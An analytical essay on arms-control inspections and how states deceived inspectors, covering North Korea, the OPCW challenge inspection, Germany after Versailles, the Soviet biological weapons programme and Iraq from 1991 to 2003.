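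- On 16 March it stated that it could not receive any inspection teams.
- On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council.

The finding came about nine months after the first mismatch and 51 days after the formal request, which was quick compared with later cases. The Board could act without establishing how much plutonium was missing, because refusing access was itself a breach. It separately found that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons.

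Refusing inspectors access still helped North Korea, because governments had to decide how to respond without knowing whether it had a few grams of plutonium or possibly enough for a bomb. About a decade later, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* stated that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

### The unused challenge inspection

In North Korea, the IAEA's own officials started the process. Officials at the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, cannot do so. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) expressed great concern about the growing number of alleged chemical attacks but reminded governments that only they can start an investigation. No government requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years from the convention's entry into force to July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's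 Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

Governments have had plenty of occasions to request an inspection. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without asking for an inspection there. SIPRI notes that OPCW investigations later established several Syrian chemical attacks from 2014 onwards, after Syria had joined. The right to request an inspection clearly did not deter Syria, although such a right could in principle deter violations even if no one used it.

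The OPCW says only that negotiators designed the procedure for a different security and political environment. The rules suggest more specific reasons. An accuser has to submit "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion, which may reveal how its intelligence services work. A guilty state may have five days to clean up, and if inspectors then find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused can cite the result in its defence. The accused can also demand an inspection in return.

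Part of this risk seems avoidable. At declared industrial plants, the convention allows at most three hours for briefing and planning after the team reaches the boundary. Undeclared sites may need longer to prepare, but it is hard to see why hiding unrelated secrets should take days.

Governments have also found easier options. The OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Germany, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. When a country invites inspectors to examine an attack on its own soil, it avoids a confrontation over access and can still get laboratory confirmation that someone used a banned chemical. But such a visit does not give inspectors access to the suspected state's laboratories or stores.

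Each year without a request probably makes the first one harder to make, because it will look like an extraordinary accusation. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent. A team might also run into mundane obstacles. At the end of May 2025, 51 member states had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, as the treaty requires, and 107 had not given the OPCW any of the required information on the radio frequencies its teams could use.

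### The case for limited access

Limits on access also protect states that have nothing illegal to hide. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces because they would have shown how weak those forces were. Archives cited by Coe and Vaynman record the Admiralty's view that some stocks were dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries did not know. British leaders worried that France would stop believing their promise to defend it against Germany.

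Companies have a comparable interest, because a chemical sample can reveal a manufacturing process. The convention therefore lets a state restrict analysis to banned substances and related compounds. Many suspect sites would also be private property, and the convention allows governments to take account of constitutional rules on property and searches, provided they do not use them to conceal a violation.

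States have some reason to fear spying, since American intelligence reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq for its own purposes. The usual remedy is neutral inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention bars citizens of both the accusing and the accused state from the inspection team. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) counted 99 verification mechanisms and found that international bodies ran only 21% of them, but 9 of the 13 that dealt with challenges. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that states would rather admit an international team than an accuser's own officers. Neutrality helps only if the accused state believes the inspectors are neutral, and North Korea accused the IAEA's staff of joining a hostile plot.

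Honest states have these reasons too, so refusing inspectors full access is weak evidence of guilt. Refusing managed access is stronger evidence. In March 1993 Blix offered to discuss ways to protect legitimate military secrets at the two sites, as long as inspectors could take samples. North Korea replied that special inspections were not open for discussion.

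## How states have deceived inspectors

Deception here means deliberately trying to make inspectors or other governments believe something false about a state's compliance. Before North Korea openly refused inspectors in 1993, it tried to mislead them by submitting an incomplete plutonium declaration and using landscaping to hide part of a suspected waste store.

A state that openly refuses an inspection is also hiding something, but everyone can see the refusal, and the IAEA Board could treat North Korea's as a breach in itself. A board rarely has such clear grounds when a state deceives inspectors.

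Honest error differs from deception in intent, because the officials who report the wrong figures believe them. How a state responds once someone points out the mistake is a rough test of which it was. A state that has made an error can usually correct it and open its records without much harm to itself, while a deceiver tends to admit only what inspectors can already prove.

### The main methods

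| Method | How it misleads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False or partial declaration | Inspectors start from the wrong baseline | Syria's incomplete declaration of its chemical weapons |
| Civilian cover | Banned work looks like ordinary industry or research | German tank designs labelled "tractors" |
| Moving or destroying evidence | Inspectors arrive at a clean site | Soviet biological institutes before the visits of 1991 |
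| Stalling at the gate | A pretext delays or limits access | A "quarantine" at a Soviet plague laboratory |
| Pressure on witnesses | Staff keep quiet or repeat the official account | Soviet officials contradicting technicians who had mentioned smallpox |
| Work done abroad | Banned work takes place where inspectors have no rights | German pilots training in the Soviet Union |
| Spying on the inspectorate | The state learns where inspectors will go next | German advance knowledge of "surprise" visits |

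The last example is mild, because the Allies had agreed to work through a German liaison committee. States usually combine several methods, and a false declaration in particular needs other methods to keep inspectors from exposing it.

In both cases below, deception helped the violators more by delaying a penalty and making it less likely than by lowering p, the chance of detection in the formula for the gain from cheating. Other governments suspected the truth fairly early in both cases.

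### Germany, 1919 to 1927

The Treaty of Versailles, which the victors imposed after the First World War, limited the German army to 100,000 men. It banned tanks, chemical weapons, submarines, military aircraft, conscription and the General Staff, which had planned Germany's wars. Three Allied commissions, for the army, navy and air force, supervised the disarmament. Article 205 entitled them to go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable (reprinted in the U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*). Few later inspectors have had such broad rights. The commissions had about 400 officers and 1,000 other staff. The largest, the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, made 33,381 visits (Tanner 1992, *From Versailles to Baghdad*).

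The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to report its stocks, fortresses and arms factories, hand over its surplus weapons and destroy them under supervision. Inspectors could watch the destruction, and they stationed officers permanently in the most important factories, over German objections. But they had no reliable count of the weapons Germany had at the start, because the treaty took effect only in January 1920. By then the army had demobilised and disposed of many weapons with no Allied officer watching. The treaty also did not define "war material", so inspectors had to decide case by case whether items such as sporting rifles counted.

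By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed almost 5.9 million rifles and carbines and 104,000 machine guns, but at one plant in Saxony inspectors found 600 hidden barrels for 105 mm guns. German liaison officers often delayed visits, citing reasons such as safety. The Control Commission resorted to paying informers up to 2.5% of the value of whatever they helped to find, with money that Germany had to advance. It claimed to have received 20 million denunciations, which is hard to believe in a country of about 60 million people.

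Germany disguised other violations in ways that left informers little to expose. The army re-created the General Staff under the name "Troops Office". From 1925 the arms manufacturer Krupp designed light, medium and heavy "tractors" that were really tanks. Koch and colleagues describe how the state airline Lufthansa, founded in 1926, provided cover for air force training.

The most secret work took place in the Soviet Union, which wanted German technology and could offer the German army a place to test banned weapons. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at the Lipetsk air base, and officers learned tank warfare at Kazan. Tanner also reports experiments with poison gas at Saratov. Some of Germany's foreign projects were arguably legal, because the treaty did not forbid German-owned firms to make arms abroad, but sending Germans abroad for military training was a breach.

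Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the army, wanted the German government to have no official knowledge of the dealings with the Soviets. That made it easier for ministers to assure the Allies of their good faith. Gustav Stresemann, chancellor in 1923 and then foreign minister, nevertheless knew of many violations and approved of them. Koch and colleagues consider the evidence for this strong.

#### Divisions among the Allies

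The Allies knew about many of the violations inside Germany but disagreed about the cause. British leaders mostly thought Germany was late because the country was in turmoil and needed more time, while French leaders mostly thought it was cheating and deserved a penalty. In June 1920 a committee under the French Marshal Foch drafted a statement accusing Germany of "bad faith", and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, had the phrase changed to "lack of goodwill". The inspectors could not settle the argument because they were divided too. One senior officer reported that Germany was generally carrying out the disarmament terms, while another section of the inspectorate saw deliberate delay.

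As long as disorder could explain the known breaches, Britain would not support a penalty unless France proved that Germany intended them. Intent is much harder to prove than the fact that a factory still has its machines, and Germany received extensions in the meantime. In May 1921 the Allies acted together and threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and by the autumn Germany had carried out most of the terms.

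The agreement did not last. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr over unpaid reparations. Germany responded with passive resistance, which stopped inspections for almost two years. Also in 1923, the Allies changed the Control Commission's voting rule from majority to unanimity, giving British officers a veto over a body that France had dominated. Inspections slowed considerably.

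A general inspection of Germany began in September 1924 and involved more than 2,000 visits. Tanner reports that it found compliance in 95% of cases. This percentage is misleading because the remaining violations included the revived General Staff, the training of short-term recruits and unconverted arms factories.

The Allies then penalized Germany by keeping their troops in the northern Rhineland beyond the withdrawal date of 10 January 1925. But they did not agree on a detailed list of violations until June, and Germany complained, with some justification, that it could not correct unspecified faults. In October Krupp began to demolish its great gun plants, and three days later the German government sent a conciliatory reply. The Allies accepted this partial compliance and decided in November to withdraw, although they still had complaints about the General Staff, the police and secret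 military associations.

#### Why control ended

In February 1926 the British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament that the Control Commission would stay until it had brought its task to "a satisfactory conclusion" (Hansard, 1926). But by then Britain and France had signed the Locarno treaties with Germany to keep the peace on its western borders, and neither wanted a new quarrel. J. H. Morgan, a British member of the commission, later said it was withdrawn in exchange for the Locarno treaties.

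In December 1926 German Social Democrats told the *Manchester Guardian* that the army had produced warplanes, bombs and poison gas in the Soviet Union and brought them to Germany. Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, made similar charges in the German parliament, and the Soviet side confirmed the cooperation. The Allies did not act on the charges. Days after the newspaper report, they agreed to withdraw the commission, which left on 31 January 1927. The League of Nations took over responsibility for investigating German compliance but did nothing.

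The commission's final report had even less effect. It reached the League in July 1927 and stayed in the archives. In November 1933, ten months after Hitler came to power, a member of parliament asked whether Britain would publish it. The minister Anthony Eden replied that this was a matter for the League (Hansard, 1933). Days later a Belgian senator had parts of the report published. *Germany's Obligations*, a newspaper account of the disclosure, mentions hidden arms, militarised police and military training for young people.

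Historians disagree about how much the inspectors missed. Some who studied captured German documents concluded that the inspectors found every important violation, but Koch and colleagues name several that the Allies never discovered, including the "tractors". Better detection would probably not have changed the outcome, since the Allies withdrew the commission even after a newspaper had revealed the most damaging secret.

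It is also debatable how much the violations of the 1920s contributed to Hitler's army. Tanner thinks historians have exaggerated the importance of the illegally trained troops, and considers the secret research and weapons testing more serious. After Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits in March 1935, Germany began to exaggerate its rearmament instead of hiding it. France overestimated German strength when German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland a year later.

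### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so at first the Soviet Union had to deceive only other governments. In 1973, a year after signing the convention, it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that researched, developed and produced biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 institutes and production plants that worked on weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military facilities. Much of their equipment also had peaceful uses, so even a photograph of it would have proved little.

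#### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, people in Sverdlovsk died of anthrax. American agencies suspected that they had inhaled spores from a military microbiology facility there. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because livestock can get anthrax.

Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and Moscow refused to let investigators in. According to the National Security Archive, an American group that publishes declassified documents, outsiders could not establish whether fewer than 100 people had died or closer to 1,000, or whether any release involved a gram of anthrax or several kilograms. Even confirming a leak would not have shown whether the facility was making weapons or studying defences against them.

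The American accusation was also weakened because it came from the same agencies as the unproven "Yellow Rain" claims. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had helped discredit those claims, also doubted that a leak had caused the outbreak. The question was still open nine years after the outbreak, when *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), a US intelligence memorandum, reported on a public meeting about it. A government that preferred not to confront Moscow could reasonably say that the experts disagreed.

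#### Defectors and visits

By the mid-1980s the United States and Britain had gathered a great deal of intelligence on the programme. According to *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002), it took a defector to make their leaders act. David Kelly, a British microbiologist, took part in all the visits that followed. His account is unusually well informed, but it gives one side's view and relies on reports that remain classified.

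Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989. President George H. W. Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, with Pasechnik's information. Internal documents published by Hoffman (2010) show that the Soviet leadership was debating the cover-up while it rejected American and British protests.

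Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat sites. The two sides then negotiated over team size, vaccinations, recording and the length of each visit, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories. The experts arrived in January 1991. In Obolensk, their hosts kept them out of plague laboratories by claiming that quarantine rules barred entry. At Koltsovo, technicians admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. In Leningrad, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt.

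The Soviet side also demanded visits in return. In December 1991 its team toured four American sites and saw derelict weapons-filling lines from the programme the United States had ended in 1969. It then accused the United States of keeping a mothballed capability. The accusation was weak, but it drew some of the discussion away from Soviet laboratories.

#### Yeltsin's admission and the end of the talks

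In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, acknowledged past Soviet violations after 13 years of denial, and blamed the Sverdlovsk outbreak on an accident at a military laboratory. The admission was less complete than it sounded, because several well-known official statements, read in context, admit neither an offensive programme nor a breach of the convention.

In a joint statement with Britain and the United States that September, Russia declared that it had stopped offensive research and agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site. It had also promised an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. When the inquiry met in November, the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on.

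The Western teams visited four more sites in October 1993 and January 1994. Russia defined each site by its legal boundaries, so the teams could enter suspicious buildings next door only if they gave up a visit elsewhere. They still saw large production lines in hardened buildings, aerosol test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines. Kelly believes this confirmed the intelligence on Soviet violations, but acknowledges that the teams never found a "smoking gun".

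Each Russian concession gave the Western governments a reason to keep talking instead of moving towards a penalty. In April 1994 they presented confidential accounts of their own former programmes, but Russia did not reciprocate. In October Russia gave a presentation that fell well short of what they expected. It never opened its military biological sites. The last meeting was in October 1995. The following April the Russian foreign minister, Yevgeny Primakov, wrote to the American secretary of state and received no answer.

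The United States and Britain therefore share responsibility for letting the process lapse. They had other business with Russia that seemed more likely to succeed, and Kelly describes keeping up political attention as the biggest challenge. The return visits had also angered the drug industry. Pfizer, an American company, was so worried about its commercial secrets that it admitted a Russian team only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The industry's anger contributed to the American rejection of the biological weapons protocol in 2001.

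No treaty body ever made a finding against the Soviet Union or Russia. In April 2002 the United States declined to certify that Russia was complying with the convention. Rissanen (2002) notes in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* that the decision hampered an American programme to reduce the threat from Russia's weapons complex, so it was a poor penalty. Russia maintains that it has no stockpile and does no illegal work, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

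### What exposed the deceptions

| Deception | Began | What exposed it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's plutonium declaration | 1992 | Samples | 2 months |
| German military work in the Soviet Union | 1921–22 | Leak by political opponents, 1926 | 5 years |
| The tainted-meat story | 1979 | Yeltsin's admission, 1992, and a study of the victims, 1994 | 13 to 15 years |
| Biopreparat's civilian cover | 1973 | Defector, 1989 | 16 years |
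| Krupp's agreement with the German army to evade the treaty | 1922 | Documents found after the Second World War | More than 20 years |

The table contains only deceptions that failed, so it cannot show how long a typical one lasts. Sampling was by far the fastest way to detect deception, but it worked in North Korea because inspectors were already inside a declared plant and had material to compare.

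Physical evidence could still be useful years later. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone that ran from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Bad meat was very unlikely to have produced that pattern. Meselson, who had doubted the American account, concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility.

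Defectors could explain what inspectors had seen. Kanatjan Alibekov, better known as Ken Alibek, was a deputy director of Biopreparat who accompanied the Soviet side during the 1991 visits. After moving to the United States, he confirmed that the Soviets had deceived the visitors. But defectors know only their own part of a programme. The National Defense University points out that even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions, and that most of what outsiders know comes from them.

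The military part of the Soviet programme remains largely hidden, so Russia cannot clear itself of suspicion. Kelly thought it remotely possible that Russia had ended its work on biological weapons, but after two decades of false accounts, other governments had little reason to believe a denial without evidence. Iraq was in a similar position by the 2003 invasion.

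## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: deception that outlasted the weapons

Iraq lied in 1991 when it denied having prohibited weapons. By the end of 1995 its denials were mostly true, but the American government still did not believe them in 2003. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the strongest powers they have ever had. The inspectors found and destroyed much of what Iraq had hidden, but they could not show that nothing was left, partly because Iraq had secretly destroyed many weapons itself, along with records that could have proved their destruction.

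### The nuclear programme that inspectors missed

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak research reactor in June 1981. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, responded by putting more money into the nuclear programme and hiding it better. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study that draws on captured Iraqi records, reports that he told his scientists to avoid foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. That ruled out plutonium and large-scale centrifuge plants. Iraq made the most progress with a 1940s method that uses giant electromagnets called calutrons to separate the uranium needed for a bomb.

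Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, explains that the main plant, at Tarmiya, had no security fence and no visible power supply. The military zone around it made a fence unnecessary, and its electricity came through an underground cable from a substation several kilometres away. Iraq bought the magnets in Europe as rough castings and finished them at home. American analysts were looking for plants that resembled American or Soviet ones, and few of them knew the old method.

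Meanwhile, IAEA inspectors were visiting Iraq's declared reactors. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later led the agency, compared it to "a beat cop with a blindfold". After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build a bomb within six months, using safeguarded reactor fuel. The Gulf War interrupted the work. *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the official American investigation published in 2004, judges that Iraq was within a few years of a nuclear weapon by January 1991.

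### UNSCOM's powers

Security Council Resolution 687 set the terms of the ceasefire in April 1991. Iraq had to declare all its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 km, then surrender them for destruction under international supervision. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest.

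Inspectors could visit any site in Iraq without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. They could take documents and samples, interview anyone, install cameras and fly over the country. UNSCOM borrowed an American U-2 spy plane for aerial photography and sent inspectors by roundabout routes so their Iraqi escorts would not guess the destination. Tucker, who served as an UNSCOM inspector, considered this the most intrusive international inspection system ever put into practice.

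In Iraq the penalty came before any finding of a violation. The Security Council had already imposed a trade embargo over the invasion of Kuwait, and it then made lifting the embargo conditional on disarmament. This should have given Iraq a strong reason to cooperate, but Koch and colleagues point out that the early resolutions did not specify exactly what would count as full compliance, and that no coalition troops stayed in Iraq to enforce inspections.

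### False declarations and secret destruction

On 18 April 1991 Iraq declared 53 Scud-type missiles and some chemical weapons. It denied having any biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons programmes, had advised declaring only what the UN and the IAEA already knew. The foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, thought that admitting to banned weapons would give the United States a pretext to attack.

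Iraq's nuclear denial collapsed in June. Guards kept an IAEA team out of a barracks at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, where the team had glimpsed calutrons on flatbed trucks. Tim Trevan, UNSCOM's former spokesman, recalled in the newspaper Dawn that inspectors could see trucks leaving by the back gate. American satellites followed the trucks to a military transport base at Fallujah. The inspectors arrived as the convoy was leaving and chased it, and Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. After a threat of military action, Iraq let inspectors see the equipment but claimed it was for civilian use. It eventually admitted that it had tried several ways of enriching uranium.

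In September another team found documents on the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi soldiers held the inspectors in a car park for four days to stop them from taking the papers. The team described the standoff to news organisations by satellite phone, and the soldiers eventually let them leave with the documents.

Iraq's most consequential deception was to secretly destroy much of what it had not declared, along with the evidence. According to an internal CIA review quoted by Time, the Iraqi leadership seems to have panicked when inspections were more intrusive than expected. Inspectors were supposed to supervise the destruction, so Iraq was violating the ceasefire terms while it disarmed.

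Saddam expected a reward for giving up weapons even though he was concealing that he had done so. In a recorded meeting in August 1991, he complained about the Americans: "They didn't give you anything in exchange, not even a piece of bread." But other governments could not know how much he had given up.

Iraqi officials also hid the purpose of buildings. At Rashdiya, where Iraq had developed centrifuges, they stripped the laboratory to its frame, removed the topsoil and built a replica with no detectable uranium. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge programme, at first assumed Saddam wanted to restart it later. By 1993 he thought the cover-up had become mainly a reaction to foreign pressure.

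### The biological programme and Hussein Kamel's defection

Iraq concealed its biological weapons for longer. It presented Al Hakam, a fermentation plant in the desert, as a producer of animal feed and a bacterial pesticide. UNSCOM noticed that a drier at the plant could make particles too fine to settle on crops but well suited to inhalation. Many inspectors still doubted that Al Hakam had made weapons, because it lacked the safety measures they expected. Iraq later admitted producing thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin there.

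Purchase records provided a second clue. Suppliers told UNSCOM that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, a nutrient for culturing bacteria, in 1988 alone. Inspectors could account for only 22 tons. Iraqi officials claimed that the other 17 tons had gone to regional clinics, all of which had burned down in riots. But Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kg a year, so the missing amount would have lasted them at least 85 years. Most of it was also the wrong type for hospital tests.

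At a meeting in May 1995, Aziz recommended admitting to a past biological programme, because France and Russia could not defend Iraq while such a large gap remained. Kamel warned against revealing that Iraq had put biological agents into weapons. In July, Iraq admitted to the programme but denied having put agents into weapons.

On 7 August Kamel fled to Jordan, where he talked to UN inspectors and American intelligence officers. Iraqi officials did not know how much he would reveal, so they listed everything he knew that Iraq had not declared, then declared it. This included biological warheads for Scud missiles and the crash programme to build a nuclear bomb. They also locked boxes of documents, microfiches and computer disks in a henhouse on Kamel's chicken farm and hinted that inspectors should look there, which made it convenient to blame him for hiding them.

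The CIA later judged the farm episode a real, if face-saving, attempt at disclosure, and concluded that Iraq's major concealment operations ended in 1995. Koch and colleagues are more suspicious because the documents would have helped Iraq rebuild its weapons, which suggests its earlier compliance was tactical. The two readings are compatible, since Iraq could have kept the papers for future use and surrendered them once Kamel had made them dangerous to keep.

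The disclosures made inspectors trust Iraq less because they revealed work that the UN had not suspected. UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq had hidden so much for four years, which led it towards the organisations that protected Saddam.

### Sensitive sites and the end of inspections

On 8 March 1996 Iraq kept an UNSCOM team out of the irrigation ministry in Baghdad for 18 hours. When inspectors got in, they found a burning incinerator. Iraq's ambassador to the UN said, "Every building has some kind of smoke coming out." In June Iraq declared five bases of the Republican Guard, an elite force, off limits. It relented after Rolf Ekéus, the head of UNSCOM, met Aziz.

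By then Iraqi leaders doubted that cooperation would ever end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". American officials gave him good reason for this doubt. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the view that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its disarmament obligations, and in October 1998 Congress made overthrowing Saddam official policy.

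Lippitz and Strait's reasoning implies that a government gains nothing by complying if it believes it will be punished anyway, however good the inspectors are at catching cheaters. Iraq's leaders seem to have come close to believing they would be punished either way, although they still made some concessions because they feared an attack.

In October 1997 Iraq accused American inspectors of spying and expelled most of them. The UN withdrew the rest in protest. In February 1998 Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated an agreement that let inspections resume, but in August Iraq announced that it would stop cooperating. It reversed that decision in November under threat of attack.

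On 15 December the IAEA reported that it had received the cooperation it needed, while UNSCOM reported new restrictions and no progress. Inspectors began leaving that night, and the United States and Britain began 70 hours of air strikes the next day. The strikes, called Operation Desert Fox, were meant to punish Iraq for obstruction, but they ended inspections for almost four years because Saddam refused to let anyone back.

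### Inspections and national intelligence

UNSCOM needed intelligence from governments because unlimited access is of little use to inspectors who do not know where to go. Several countries gave it satellite photographs, defectors' reports and trade information, and lent it experts from their weapons laboratories. Tucker acknowledges that national interests influenced many inspectors, perhaps without their realising it.

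In January 1999, American newspapers citing officials reported that the United States had collected its own intelligence through UNSCOM and had used a UN team to place listening devices in Iraq. Iraq had used its 1997 accusation as a pretext for obstruction, but the accusation was not baseless.

Inspectors looking for hidden documents wanted to know which units guarded them, how those units communicated and where they moved. The same information would help someone trying to bomb Iraq or kill Saddam. Coe and Vaynman describe this danger, and Saddam had particular reason to fear it because the CIA had supported efforts to overthrow him. The use of inspections for espionage gave Iraq a legitimate complaint alongside its false ones, and made it harder for UNSCOM to present itself as neutral.

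Iraq also spied on the inspectors. Its agents bugged hotel rooms, tapped telephones and infiltrated UNSCOM's Baghdad office. When Ekéus met Kamel in Jordan, Kamel recognised the UN interpreter as one of his own agents.

Surprise inspections after 1992 repeatedly found nothing, which Tucker, writing in 1996, blamed on this spying. Spying probably did spoil some inspections, but Iraq had destroyed most of its hidden weapons in 1991, so there was nothing to find at many sites.

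### Why Iraq kept obstructing

Even after most of its weapons were gone, Iraq behaved as if it had a great deal to hide. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a report by American investigators, concluded that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had banned weapons, an explanation known as "deterrence by doubt". Saddam believed that chemical weapons had helped stop Iranian offensives during the two countries' war from 1980 to 1988. Ali Hasan al-Majid, one of his closest associates, told investigators that Saddam wanted to avoid looking weak. Saddam compared inspections to a blow on a warrior's wrist, which can disable a strong arm.

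The evidence for deterrence by doubt is indirect and comes largely from prisoners who feared prosecution. Majid said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. *Sanctions with Inspectors* finds no new support for the explanation in the Iraqi records, which show Saddam and his advisers looking for ways to end sanctions. In 1998 Saddam told colleagues who might have suspected a secret arsenal, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Iraq also publicly denied having the weapons, which would have undercut any effort to convince Iran that it had them. Saddam may still have welcomed Iran's uncertainty, even if he did not obstruct inspectors to create it.

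A different explanation is that Iraq was protecting Saddam's life. His guards and security services had also helped hide weapons documents, so UNSCOM's search for the documents led to his palaces, bodyguards and communications. This explanation fits the timing and location of the worst disputes after 1995. It could also explain why the IAEA reported better cooperation than UNSCOM in 1998, although Iraq had also been more open about its nuclear work since Kamel's defection. It does not explain the false declarations of 1991, which Iraq made before inspectors came near his guards.

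*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) explains more of the period. Iraq had no safe way to start telling the truth, because each new admission proved that it had lied before and made governments less willing to lift sanctions. But continued denial left gaps in the record that also kept sanctions in place.

Iraq's missile records illustrate this dilemma. Iraq had documents on how it had used and destroyed its Scud propellant, which would have helped to show that no missiles were left. But they would also have revealed that Iraq had made its own oxidiser, a propellant ingredient, before 1991, so Iraq hid or destroyed them. UNSCOM then could not account for the propellant and suspected that Iraq had a secret missile force.

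Braut-Hegghammer adds that Saddam could not rely on subordinates to carry out his orders, which economists call a principal-agent problem. Officials feared he would punish them for a damaging disclosure, even an authorised one. *Regime Strategic Intent* does not use the term but supports her account. It describes aides acting on what they took to be implied orders, and says Saddam tried to stay out of the details of dealing with the UN after 1991. Senior officials told their staff to prepare sites so that inspections would go smoothly, and the hurried preparation looked like a cover-up.

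*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts the dilemma but argues that this account puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. In the paper's view, the United States made the problem worse by failing to convince Iraq that full disclosure would ever bring sanctions relief. This seems right for the years after 1995, but in 1991 the main obstacle was Iraq's decision to lie before it had tested whether honesty would end the sanctions.

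### The return of inspectors and the invasion

The Security Council had replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), but Iraq did not let its inspectors in. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the American government worried that Iraq might give weapons to terrorists. In November 2002 the Council found Iraq in "material breach" and offered it a final chance to comply. Inspectors returned that month, and Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages.

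Hans Blix, who now led UNMOVIC, told the Council on 27 January 2003 that his inspectors had found some undeclared chemical rockets and that two new missiles had flown farther than 150 km in tests. He said Iraq had not adequately explained what had happened to its anthrax, its chemical bombs or its work on the nerve agent VX. ElBaradei reported in February that the IAEA had found no evidence of current banned nuclear activity.

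Neither report established that Iraq had a stockpile. Blix had identified items that Iraq could not account for, which might have meant hidden weapons or missing paperwork. By then Iraqi officials were making what Blix called an "almost frantic" effort to supply evidence and witnesses, but they had few records left. At a dinner in Baghdad in February, one official told him that war was coming whatever Iraq did.

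Inspectors left on 18 March, and the invasion began two days later. American and allied investigators then searched Iraq without the limits that inspectors had faced. Their interim report of October 2003, as summarised by the Acronym Institute, described a secret network of laboratories with equipment suitable for chemical and biological research, but no weapons. The final report a year later reached much the same conclusion about stockpiles. The table, based on Koch and colleagues, compares the final report with the inspectors' reports of early 1999.

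| Area | What inspectors had established by 1999 | What remained open | What investigators concluded in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No weapons-usable material left in Iraq | Whether Iraq had hidden equipment | Saddam ended the programme in 1991 |
| Missiles | The fate of 817 of 819 Scuds | Warheads, propellant and home-made missiles | Iraq kept no Scud-type missiles after 1991 |
| Chemical | Destruction of more than 38,000 munitions and almost 700 tons of agent | VX production and munitions Iraq said it had used or destroyed | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 |
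| Biological | Destruction of the main plant and 22 tons of growth medium | How many weapons Iraq had made and whether any were left | Iraq apparently destroyed its weapons but kept some seed stocks |

American forces later recovered thousands of chemical munitions, but these were remnants of programmes from the 1980s. Investigators also concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild some of his arsenal once sanctions ended, though he had no written plan. Iraq was therefore not innocent, but the invasion was still a mistaken punishment in that its main public justification was a stockpile that no longer existed. According to Time, 4,486 American and 318 allied troops died in the war, along with untold thousands of Iraqis.

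Better evidence might not have prevented the war. In *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?*, Stieb (2023) divides historians into those who think Washington mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorism, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second group is right, clearer inspection reports would have removed a justification for the war but not the motive. In March 2003, President George W. Bush said privately that "if Saddam Hussein leaves, we'll go in anyway," which suggests that disarmament was not his only aim.

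### How a disarmed state came to look guilty

The CIA reviewed its mistake in a January 2006 report called *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive (2012) obtained after almost six years. *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012) quotes the agency's admission that analysts spent too little time considering whether Iraq had changed its behaviour. They treated Iraq's 1995 disclosures as further proof that it was good at hiding things.

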